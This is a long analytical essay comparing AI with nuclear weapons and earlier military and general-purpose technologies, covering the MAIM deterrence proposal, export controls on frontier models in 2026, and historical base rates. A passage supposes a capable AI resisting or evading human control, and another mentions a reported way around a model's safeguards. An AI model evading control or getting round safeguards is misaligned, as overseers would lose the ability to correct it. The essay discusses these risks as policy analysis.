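*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that would need no treaty. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

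If a state racing to build superintelligent AI loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Either outcome would harm its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. A government that expects this response gains little by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD).

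| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate through AI |
| The threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Sabotage of the AI project |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The rival's ability to sabotage |
| What has to stay exposed | Both countries' cities | Both countries' AI projects |

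They believe that something like this already exists, because AI projects are so hard to protect. Data centres above ground are vulnerable to missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Their theory also fits the fact that a "Manhattan Project" for AI would not be secret like the original. A huge new data centre would be visible from space, and China would know what the Americans hoped to achieve with it.

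Deterrence of this kind requires that rivals can tell when someone has crossed the line. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss. In 1949 an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts. Superintelligence can't be detected this way, and the same article suggests that people may recognize it only gradually, even in the country that builds it.

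Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can spy on one another's AI companies and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Eventually AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, which would protect commercial secrets. A government would probably learn a good deal from espionage, but under MAIM it would have to judge an unfinished project whose future abilities even its builders may not know. Counting the missiles the Soviet Union had built was a much easier task, yet the American estimates behind the missile gap were wrong for years. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre, and a missed warning would mean that deterrence had failed.

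A threat must also be credible. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and a government might hesitate to risk its cities over a project that could turn out to be ordinary. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that milder steps would usually be enough, so nobody would have to start with bombing. It also recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step means and build large data centres away from cities.

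This makes the threat easier to believe but also less frightening. Covert sabotage works best when the victim does not notice it, but a deterrent works only if the other side knows about it. A state that sees only unexplained delays may carry on with its project. Deterrence also requires a promise that states that comply will be safe. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project is too risky. The most nervous government would then set the limit, and a company running a popular chatbot could not be sure whether it had crossed it.

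Survivability under MAD depends on well-protected weapons, whereas MAIM requires each side to keep its ability to sabotage the other while leaving its own projects exposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors would like an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They add that states would still have nuclear weapons, so they would have other ways to threaten a rival even if sabotage stopped working.

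Nuclear forces became harder to destroy as the Cold War went on, which made retaliation more certain, but the ability to sabotage a rival's AI projects might weaken over time. A state that was ahead could use its AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks, or learn to train models at many scattered sites. Gavin's history is discouraging on this point because it suggests that Washington never fully accepted its own vulnerability, even after it signed the treaty. Unlike the destruction of a city, the damage from sabotage would also often be temporary, because a state can restart a training run.

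The most serious problem is the timing of the response. Under MAD, a country that waits can still retaliate, but under MAIM, one that waits too long may permanently lose its chance to respond, so MAIM relies on a readiness to strike first. Its defenders can say that the strike would hit machines, not people, and that expecting it should deter countries from starting a project that would provoke it. But if both governments thought a decisive breakthrough was near, each would have a reason to act early, as some German generals thought they had in 1914.

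History gives the theory mixed support. Officials in Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both as examples of what fear can lead people to consider. Yet the United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025. The closest parallel to an American attempt at dominance through AI is the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union knew about it from spies and, as far as historians know, copied it without trying to sabotage it.

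A defender of MAIM could fairly reply that the stakes would be higher this time. China's bomb did not threaten to make China master of the world, and few people in 1945 thought America's lead would be permanent. But then the theory rests more on the expected power of superintelligence than on nuclear history. MAIM is more convincing as an explanation of why rivals would be tempted to interfere than as a reason to expect the threat of interference to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for states to agree on inspections.

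Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that work should stop unless the chance was below about three in a million, though the figure comes from a 1959 interview and may owe something to hindsight. Hendrycks and colleagues see less caution today. They fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

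### What critics of the comparison stress

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why nuclear controls will not work for AI. The most basic is that AI has so many civilian uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's politically important use is the bomb. People use AI for almost everything, and most military uses will be in areas like planning and logistics. A government would therefore give up much more by restricting AI the way it restricts plutonium.

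The second objection is that the materials for AI are harder to control than those for a bomb. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make, so the states that have them can refuse to share. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Smugglers have brought large numbers of these into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a model needs, and once a model exists, people can copy it without limit. Hatz also points out that inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips give off none.

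This argument is strong for models but weaker for chips. Uranium ore is fairly common, so Groves's attempt to buy up the world's good deposits did not stop Stalin, who found ore in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The ability to enrich uranium or turn it into plutonium was scarce because it required huge, specialized plants. Chips are more like enriched uranium and plutonium than critics acknowledge, since they too depend on factories that very few countries can build. Export controls bought time in both cases. AI Frontiers accepts that chip controls can buy time, and says that governments then have to decide how to use it.

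The third objection is that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner. The article allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its maker a lasting lead. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, adds that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

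North Korea supports the claim about crude bombs, because a small arsenal has given it protection out of proportion to its wealth. But the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949 counts against a sharp division between states with the bomb and states without it. In those years it mattered a great deal how many bombs the United States had, how fast it could assemble them and whether planes could deliver them. Although a state either had the bomb or didn't, the power it gave grew over two decades. The power gained from a breakthrough in AI might also grow gradually, since a state would still have to build the technology into its economy and armed forces. This is a reason to expect slower change than the date of the breakthrough would suggest.

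Critics also point out that governments built the bomb, while companies are building AI. Gibbons finds one useful parallel in how much a single person can decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would be less direct, because it would depend on what others did with the model. People have objected to this concentration of power in both cases, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

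The Modern War Institute also notes that a sufficiently capable AI system might itself resist or evade control, a risk with no nuclear counterpart. Nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through locks, orders and treaties. Deterrence theory depends on governments deciding whether to use their weapons, and it offers little help if they don't.

### Negotiated limits, and the export controls of June 2026

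The line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology is less clear than people often claim when they contrast it with AI, which they say has no such line. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began because governments disagreed about where the line was. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful. The line between enrichment for power stations and enrichment for bombs is also partly a matter of agreement, as the long dispute with Iran shows. Governments settled on rules that enough states would accept, even when stricter ones would have worked better.

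The lack of an obvious limit for AI makes agreement harder but not impossible, since nuclear negotiators could at least count warheads and weigh uranium. They had also seen what happened to Hiroshima. Röhrlich warns against assuming that this shock alone persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, and several leaders doubted that they could stop it.

The contrast between private AI and state-owned bombs also looks less sharp than it did before June 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer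 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to PYMNTS.

Washington had thus used export controls, long a tool of nuclear policy, to remove a commercial product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The Center for American Progress calls the result effectively a licensing system. The government had still not published its framework for such decisions by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that nobody outside government could tell which models it covered. The state can evidently decide within hours who may use American AI that companies build and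 pay for.

The episode is poor evidence that the government can contain a dangerous ability. Anthropic said that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws without a workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was right, foreigners could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. A writer quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was mainly continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

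The order could also work only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once a model has been published for download, its developer cannot withdraw it, and export controls have to target something else, such as chips (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No American order can recall a Chinese model from a server in Brazil or Germany. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. What happened in June suggests that a government can do this for hosted models, though rather clumsily.

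The order's treatment of allies has a close precedent in nuclear history. Its ban on foreign nationals made no exception for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards. In 1946 Congress likewise passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain decided within months to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Few allies could build a leading AI model today, so a country that no longer trusted the United States to provide access might download a model instead, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

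## How often has a new military technology changed the strategic order?

The atomic bomb is an unusual precedent, because most new weapons change the strategic order very little. Of the many that officials and manufacturers have called revolutionary, some never worked, and others worked but did not change which states were most powerful or what people expected of war. People who doubt that AI will transform world politics often start from this record. It is a good reason to distrust claims about any single AI weapon, but a weaker guide to the effects of AI as a whole.

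### The sceptics' case

In 2019 the political scientists Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge edited a journal issue on cyber weapons, AI, 3D printing and other emerging technologies. Their main claim, quoted in *Article Review 137* (Grauer 2020), was that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict". The studies in the issue mostly found that a technology's effects depend on circumstances and on how people choose to use it.

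Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens when rivals both invest more in cyber weapons. Attackers gain at first, since they need only a few software flaws that the defender has missed. As investment grows, the defender finds and repairs most of the flaws an attacker could use, and the defence gains the advantage. Someone who studied only the early stage would wrongly forecast that further investment would keep favouring attackers.

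The closest thing to a historical test is Talmadge (2019), *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, which examined three Cold War cases that together covered new nuclear weapons, precise targeting, and the systems commanders use to control their forces. Talmadge asked whether these technologies had caused escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided, or had only sped up escalation that had other causes. She mostly found the second. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and the pressure to escalate came from political and military aims.

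One of her cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a review of her article, NATO made this threat when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. Western leaders grew more cautious as the technology improved and the plan became practical. If weapons had been driving the threats, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved. Talmadge's preliminary findings in *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* are similar. They also indicate that where new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually intended it to, which fits Gavin's doubts about accidental wars.

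The finding rests on only three cases, and none of them can show what causes the worst kind of escalation, because the Cold War never became a nuclear war. South Asian Voices also doubts that the finding applies fully to India and Pakistan, which share a contested border and differ greatly in strength. There, a small improvement on one side might convince the other that it must strike first. The review still accepts that policy matters more than technology, noting that India bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 without the advanced French fighters it was waiting for.

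A cause that is necessary but not sufficient can also matter a great deal. In the dispute over Taiwan, a technology that only sped up escalation would be dangerous because the other causes already exist. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig complains that studies of new technology and nuclear strategy too often ignore this kind of geopolitical context.

Talmadge studied whether wars escalate, which is also a narrower question than whether the strategic order changes. A technology could have no effect on escalation and still make one state much stronger than the rest.

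### Four weapons that were going to change everything

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) collects examples of American overconfidence. Herbert Lin is a Stanford physicist and a former staff member of the House Armed Services Committee. The table combines his account of four technologies with public cost figures.

| Technology | What supporters expected | Dates and cost | Result |
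|---|---|---|---|
| Early missile defence | Rockets that would stop Soviet or Chinese nuclear missiles | Late 1950s to 1976; the last version, Safeguard, cost about $6 billion | One site, in North Dakota, which shut within months of opening in 1975 |
| Rail gun | A naval gun that uses electricity to fire shells over 200 nautical miles | About $500 million over 15 years, to 2021 | The US Navy cancelled it, then returned to it |
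| Hypersonic weapons | Manoeuvring missiles, at over five times the speed of sound, that defences cannot stop | Almost $15 billion in American projects, 2015–2024 | Russia has used them in Ukraine without decisive effect |
| Airborne laser | A Boeing 747 that shoots down missiles just after launch | About $5 billion, 1996–2011 | One prototype, which the Pentagon retired |

Supporters were very confident. In 1966 the secretary of the army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. Sheila Widnall, a secretary of the air force, thought the airborne laser might rank with the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip.

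The four disappointed for different reasons. The Soviet Union could overwhelm missile defences by building more warheads. The rail gun launched projectiles at impressive speeds in tests, but it wore out its barrels, had a low rate of fire and needed more electricity than most ships could supply. The airborne laser destroyed a missile in a 2010 test, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that using it in war would mean keeping a fleet of 747s circling inside enemy airspace. Hypersonic missiles work, but Ukraine has intercepted many of them, and Lin writes that those that got through have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

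To change a war, a new weapon therefore has to work, survive heavy use, fit a plausible plan of battle and improve on what armies already have. If it had an even chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four one time in sixteen. These odds are only illustrative, but they show how a weapon can pass its first tests and still be unlikely to change a war. A weapon that does change a war may still not change the strategic order.

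Lin chose his four cases to illustrate overconfidence, so they can't be used to estimate how often new military technologies disappoint. He also thinks it unfair to condemn a technology for its first setbacks, and progress on the rail gun supports him. Forces News' *Furious firepower* reports that Japan has fired one from a ship and hit a target vessel. China has test-fired a prototype guided projectile whose electronics survived the launch, according to *China's rail gun milestone* (Chen, 2026). The US Navy now wants rail guns for its planned Trump-class battleships. *General Atomics "Enthusiastic" About Railgun Renaissance That Goes Beyond The United States* (Trevithick and Seck, 2026) explains that Congress may never pay for those ships, but that the manufacturer says the gun would suit any ship and foreign customers are interested.

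Lin's statement that nobody has documented a laser kill in battle also needs qualifying. Israel said in 2025 that its lasers had shot down drones launched from Lebanon. Those lasers were much smaller than the airborne laser and had a more modest purpose, which suggests that a technology may become useful after people have given up on its most ambitious application.

Lin argues that experienced officials keep expecting too much partly because optimism helps programmes keep their funding. A manager who reports every problem may lose money to a rival programme, so the reports that reach Congress are likely to be hopeful even if the manager has doubts. Military culture also rewards people who refuse to call a task impossible. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, argued that a shield against Soviet missiles was so desirable that the United States would find a way to build it.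 The Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme to develop the shield, cost tens of billions of dollars and led to no deployed weapon.

These incentives affect claims about AI too. General James Rainey, who led the command that plans the US Army's future, said in 2024 that the current changes were as significant as the nuclear arms race and potentially even the Industrial Revolution. Lin treats such remarks as evidence of what officials consider important, not of what AI has achieved.

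### The fallacy of the last move

Some weapons work as well as their makers hoped but bring little lasting advantage because the rival gets them too. Lin calls the failure to foresee this the *fallacy of the last move*, the belief that a new weapon will settle a competition for good. He traces the term to Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

His main example is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970 to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles and get past Soviet defences. The Soviet Union took about five years to make warheads small enough to match them, though American policymakers had assumed it would need a generation. Soviet missiles were also larger, so each could carry more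 warheads.

MIRVs then made both sides less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. Destroying all the enemy's silos would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. It would take only 667 missiles with three warheads each, or 200 with ten, which the largest Soviet missiles could carry. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker would still have 800 missiles left. MIRVs therefore gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. They were less dangerous on submarines, because an enemy had little hope of destroying the missiles on a submarine it couldn't find.

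The time a rival needs to respond to a new technology varies widely. DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, far less than the Soviet Union needed for MIRVs. American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter in 2017. A 34-year lead is long enough to matter in several wars, even if it is not permanent. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to be wary of the word "decisive", but forecasters cannot use it to estimate how long an advantage will last.

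It also assumes that the rival can still respond. People who expect AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage dispute that assumption. The history of MIRVs cannot refute them, because American MIRVs did not stop Soviet engineers from building their own. That history does show that confident officials can badly underestimate a rival's engineers.

### GPS and Amara's law

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a technology that later becomes essential. In the 1970s many people in the American armed forces doubted that they needed the satellite navigation system now called GPS. In 1977 government auditors criticised the programme because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Some receivers that troops carried in the 1991 Gulf War weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Today nearly every American military vehicle, aircraft and guided weapon relies on GPS,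 and the armed forces worry that they depend on it too much.

Lin explains both mistakes with *Amara's law*, the futurist Roy Amara's claim that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, many of which fail because other necessary equipment is missing or too expensive. Later, engineers solve the practical problems, and people find indirect uses that nobody planned. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, illustrated this with electricity. Its obvious use as a weapon would have been to electrocute enemy soldiers, but its military importance came from radio, radar, computers and satellites.

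Amara's law has two weaknesses as a forecasting rule. It does not define when the short run ends, so forecasters who turn out wrong can claim, as experts did to Tetlock, that only the date was off. It is also based on technologies that survived. GPS is famous because it succeeded, and Lin acknowledges that people hear little about inventions that proved not worth the trouble. The law's claim that people underestimate long-run effects does not hold for weapons that had none.

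GPS also shows that a technology can transform how armies fight without much changing the strategic order. It did not change the ranking of states, because it strengthened the United States when it was already the strongest, and Russia, China and the European Union later built their own systems.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Famous mistakes are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong. Kott and Perconti (2018) tried to measure this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in about 2020 from five sets of works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists then scored the predictions they each felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

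The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information (sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems) averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50. Several of these were about lasers and electromagnetic guns, and some contradicted each other. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected none on any aircraft or ground vehicle.

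An earlier study by Richard Albright found the same difference. It examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because steady trends in performance and cost were already visible in 1967. AI has similar trends, which is some reason to take forecasts of its capabilities seriously.

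But Kott and Perconti's test was generous. They counted a prediction as true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had never helped win a battle or reached an ordinary army unit. Both worked for the Army Research Laboratory, which uses such forecasts, and the people who judged the predictions were also army employees. A study by Shannon Fye and colleagues was stricter about dates. A 20-year forecast, for example, had to come true within six years of the predicted date, and only 14 percent of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded. People seem to be much better at predicting what engineers will eventually build than when they will build it.

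They also did not count technologies that appeared but that no one in their sources had predicted, which they call a profound limitation. These cases would test the second half of Amara's law. A forecaster could be right about every technology they predicted and still miss the most important one.

### The technologies that did change the order

Gunpowder, steam power and nuclear weapons are the usual examples of technologies that changed the strategic order. The table gives rough dates, and historians would argue about several of them.

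| Technology | Starting point | Change in the strategic order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Cannon in Europe, 1320s | Siege guns help rich monarchs defeat smaller states, by the 1490s | About 170 years |
| Steamships | First steam warship, about 1815 | European navies can fight their way up Chinese rivers, 1839–1842 | About 25 years |
| Railways | First line between major cities, 1830 | Germany replaces France as the strongest land power in Europe, 1871 | About 40 years |
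| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | Great powers become much more cautious about war, from 1945; each superpower can destroy the other, by the mid-1960s | 7 years to first use, about 27 to mutual vulnerability |

Early cannon were slow and unreliable, but in 1494 Charles VIII of France took mobile bronze guns to Italy, where strong fortresses fell within hours or days. Such guns were expensive, which favoured large kingdoms over nobles and city-states, though historians dispute how much this contributed to the growth of the modern state. Within about 40 years Italian engineers were building low, thick walls with angled bastions, and sieges became slow again. A king in 1494 who expected the attackers' advantage to last would have committed the last-move fallacy, much as American officials did in 1970.

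Railways mattered most to states that could organize them. When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, it sent its army to the front on five lines, while Austria had one. In 1870 the German states moved about 460,000 men to the French border in 18 days. France had good railways too, but its mobilization was chaotic, and many of its soldiers arrived late or without equipment. Germany's victory also owed much to conscription, steel artillery and good staff work.

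In both cases the change looked sudden because a war revealed it. The French army was widely considered the best in Europe until the summer of 1870, although Prussia had been preparing its railways and staff for years. An AI advantage could likewise grow without changing how governments rank one another until a crisis tests it, so calm before then would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

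The result depends heavily on the starting dates in the table. Chinese armies used gunpowder weapons in the tenth century, so counting from then would add nearly 400 years to the figure for gunpowder. For AI, the starting date could be the 1950s, when researchers named the field, or 2022, when ChatGPT made it famous. If we count from the 1950s, AI has already taken longer than the railway did. If we count from 2022, a change in the next few years would be faster than any precedent in the table except the bomb.

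### What should a forecaster count?

A base rate depends on which technologies are counted and what qualifies as changing the strategic order, and both are open to dispute. The 81 predictions that Kott and Perconti studied suggest a rate close to zero, since most of those technologies exist and probably none has changed the ranking of the leading states, though armed drones might yet do so. But the list is full of things like guided mortar rounds, which nobody expected to transform world politics, and they left out nuclear weapons from the start.

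A list of only gunpowder, steam and nuclear weapons gives a base rate of 100 percent, because people remember these technologies for the changes they caused. A fairer list would include every weapon that somebody called revolutionary, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

Counting changes per decade avoids the need to list every technology. There have been nearly 23 decades since 1800. The table shows how the estimate varies with the definition of a fundamental change, assuming that such changes are independent and equally likely in every decade.

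| What counts as a fundamental change since 1800 | Number | Chance per decade | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 4% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons and railways | 2 | 9% | 17% |
| Nuclear weapons, railways, steamships, aircraft and precision-guided weapons | 5 | 22% | 39% |

The estimates range from 9 to 39 percent entirely because the definition varies. They are the chances that some technology will change the strategic order, not that AI will. Even a careful definition would leave great uncertainty with so few events, and the rate of invention has not been constant since 1800.

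The count also depends on whether a technology must change the rules of conflict, the ranking of states, or both. Nuclear weapons changed the rules much more than the ranking. Railways helped to change the ranking, but great powers went on fighting each other. Almost no technology has transformed both within a decade, though many have brought a major change in at least one over some period. The claim that "very few technologies" have changed the strategic order can therefore be true under a strict definition, even if AI has large effects under a looser one.

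### Is AI a single weapon?

Lin leaves AI off his list of weapons because he thinks it is a different kind of technology. He distinguishes *artifactual* technologies, which provide a physical capability such as range or speed, from *architectural* ones, which organize other things. The shipping container, for example, transformed trade because ships, cranes and lorries could all handle it. Founders of new defence companies argue that AI is architectural too. A rail gun can only fire shells, whereas AI can help an army aim guns, find targets, plan supplies and repair aircraft.

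This is a good reason not to compare AI with the rail gun, but it doesn't show that AI will succeed. Lin thinks people have to judge military AI one use at a time, and his examples are mixed. One American system predicts part failures in more than 3,000 aircraft, so crews can make repairs early. Another, which looked for missiles in images, was right only about 25 percent of the time when the camera angle and the number of missiles changed, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Marines evaded a third system by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults. These failures came from older, narrow systems, so they are poor evidence about what the best models can do in 2026, but they do suggest that success in a familiar test may not carry over to a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to fool the machine.

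Grauer raises a related objection to the sceptics. The studies that Sechser, Narang and Talmadge collected examine technologies one at a time, but armies will use them together. Grauer argues that earlier inventions tended to improve one kind of military activity, while today's affect many at once. Their combined effect could differ from what separate studies would predict.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, suggest that new technologies might together threaten a country's ability to retaliate, even if none could do so alone. AI might sort through images from sensors all over the world to find mobile missiles and submarines, which swarms of drones or very fast conventional missiles might then destroy. The contributors to the essays they introduce are, on the whole, pessimistic about stability in the short to medium term. Lin's pessimism here is compatible with his doubts about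 new weapons, because a weapon that disappoints can still be dangerous if leaders trust it too much in a crisis. But Trinkunas and Lin also note that the new technologies used in the war in Ukraine have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation.

Combining technologies also has a poor record. In the early 2000s the US Army began the Future Combat System, which was supposed to link light vehicles, drones, sensors and guided weapons into one network. The army spent at least $19 billion before the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. The network needed every part to work, along with the tens of millions of lines of code connecting them. Researchers at the think tank RAND later found that the programme's managers had felt they should stay positive instead of dwelling on problems.

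AI could make this kind of project easier, since it can write and test much of the code. Defence start-ups promise to improve their systems in weeks, where traditional contractors take years. Lin doubts that they can keep this pace in large programmes, because the armed forces still have to certify new systems, protect secrets and test equipment under realistic conditions. Ukraine has adapted its drones very quickly, but it has had help from Western intelligence, steady supplies and operators who learned their skills in combat.

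## How fast have general-purpose technologies shifted power between states?

If AI is more like electricity than like a rail gun, forecasters need to know how quickly such technologies have shifted power between states. In the best-studied cases, a general-purpose technology took roughly 25 to 70 years to clearly help one leading economy pull ahead of another. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest argument that such delays are normal. He explains well why the gains came late, but his three cases cannot show that AI must take as long.

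### Two theories of what makes a state rise

Scholars of the rise and fall of great powers have mostly looked for a *leading sector*, a new, fast-growing industry that supposedly gives the state that controls it an economic lead. In this account, a country pioneers the industry and earns very high profits while it stays ahead of its competitors. Cotton played this role for Britain, and chemicals are said to explain Germany's rise. Once rivals learn to make the same products, the profits fall, and the country needs another new industry to keep its lead.

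Ding disputes this account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a new industry is usually a small part of an economy, so even complete control of it adds little to national productivity. A general-purpose technology can raise output in hundreds of industries, but only after people in each of them have worked out how to use it. The country whose firms adopt the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. Adoption requires many competent engineers, and Ding calls the schools, courses and professional associations that train them *skill infrastructure*.

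| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Early, while the pioneer has few competitors | Decades later, after most industries have adopted the technology |
| Where they arise | In one or a few new industries | Across the economy |
| Which institutions matter | Top laboratories, star scientists, protection of secrets | Broad engineering education, technical associations |
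| What this suggests for AI | Keep the best models and chips from rivals | Train many people to apply AI, and help ordinary firms use it |

A short lead matters much more under the first theory, because a country whose AI models are a year ahead might earn enough in that year to strengthen its position for much longer.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

The timing of Britain's economic growth fits the gradual spread of machinery and cheap iron through many trades better than the leading-sector account, in which cotton profits drove the whole economy. Cotton grew from under 3 percent of British industrial output in 1770 to about 17 percent in 1801, so on that account growth should have surged around then. But the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that income per person grew by only about half a percent a year between 1801 and 1831, and about twice as fast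 over the next three decades. Steam took even longer to have its main effect. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts found that steam contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850.

France had scientists as good as Britain's and, from 1794, an elite engineering school, the École polytechnique, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. Ding gives some of the credit to mechanics' institutes, which offered workers evening lectures. These institutes spread in the 1820s, so they can help explain why Britain's lead grew but not how it began.

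In the second industrial revolution, between about 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain, first in total output in the early 1870s and then in output per person around 1900. Germany dominated the most glamorous new industry, synthetic dyes, and its firms made more than four fifths of the world's supply by 1913. Yet German output per person was still about a quarter below Britain's that year. Germany's case is probably the best single piece of evidence against the leading-sector theory.

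American manufacturers were better than British ones at using machine tools to make interchangeable parts. The method developed in US government armouries in the first half of the nineteenth century, then spread to sewing machines, farm equipment and bicycles. Britain knew about it and bought American machines for its Enfield rifle factory in the 1850s, but American firms used the method in far more industries. Many of their engineers trained at colleges that Congress had supported with land grants since 1862.

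Electricity, the favourite precedent for AI, cannot explain why America overtook Britain, because it had little effect on American productivity before the 1920s. Machine tools may not fully explain it either. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry has found that American factories were already about twice as productive as British ones around 1870. After that, America gained on Britain mainly in services and by moving workers out of farming.

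Ding's third case is Japan, which failed to overtake the United States. It led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and in 1986 its semiconductor sales passed America's. The leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have become the world's leading economy. Instead it stagnated after 1990, while American productivity growth accelerated from about 1995 as shops, banks and warehouses learned to use computers. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, calculate that the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan between 2000 and 2005. But Japanese share and property prices had also collapsed in the early 1990s, and the banking crisis that followed would have hurt Japan however many computers its firms had.

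The table gives rough intervals for the three cases.

| Technology | Starting point | Economic change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-powered machinery | Watt's patent, 1769 | Britain is far ahead of other industrial economies, about 1840 | About 70 years |
| Interchangeable parts | Large-scale use in American armouries, 1840s | The United States passes Britain in output per person, about 1900 | About 60 years |
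| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | American productivity pulls away from Japan's, from 1995 | About 25 years |

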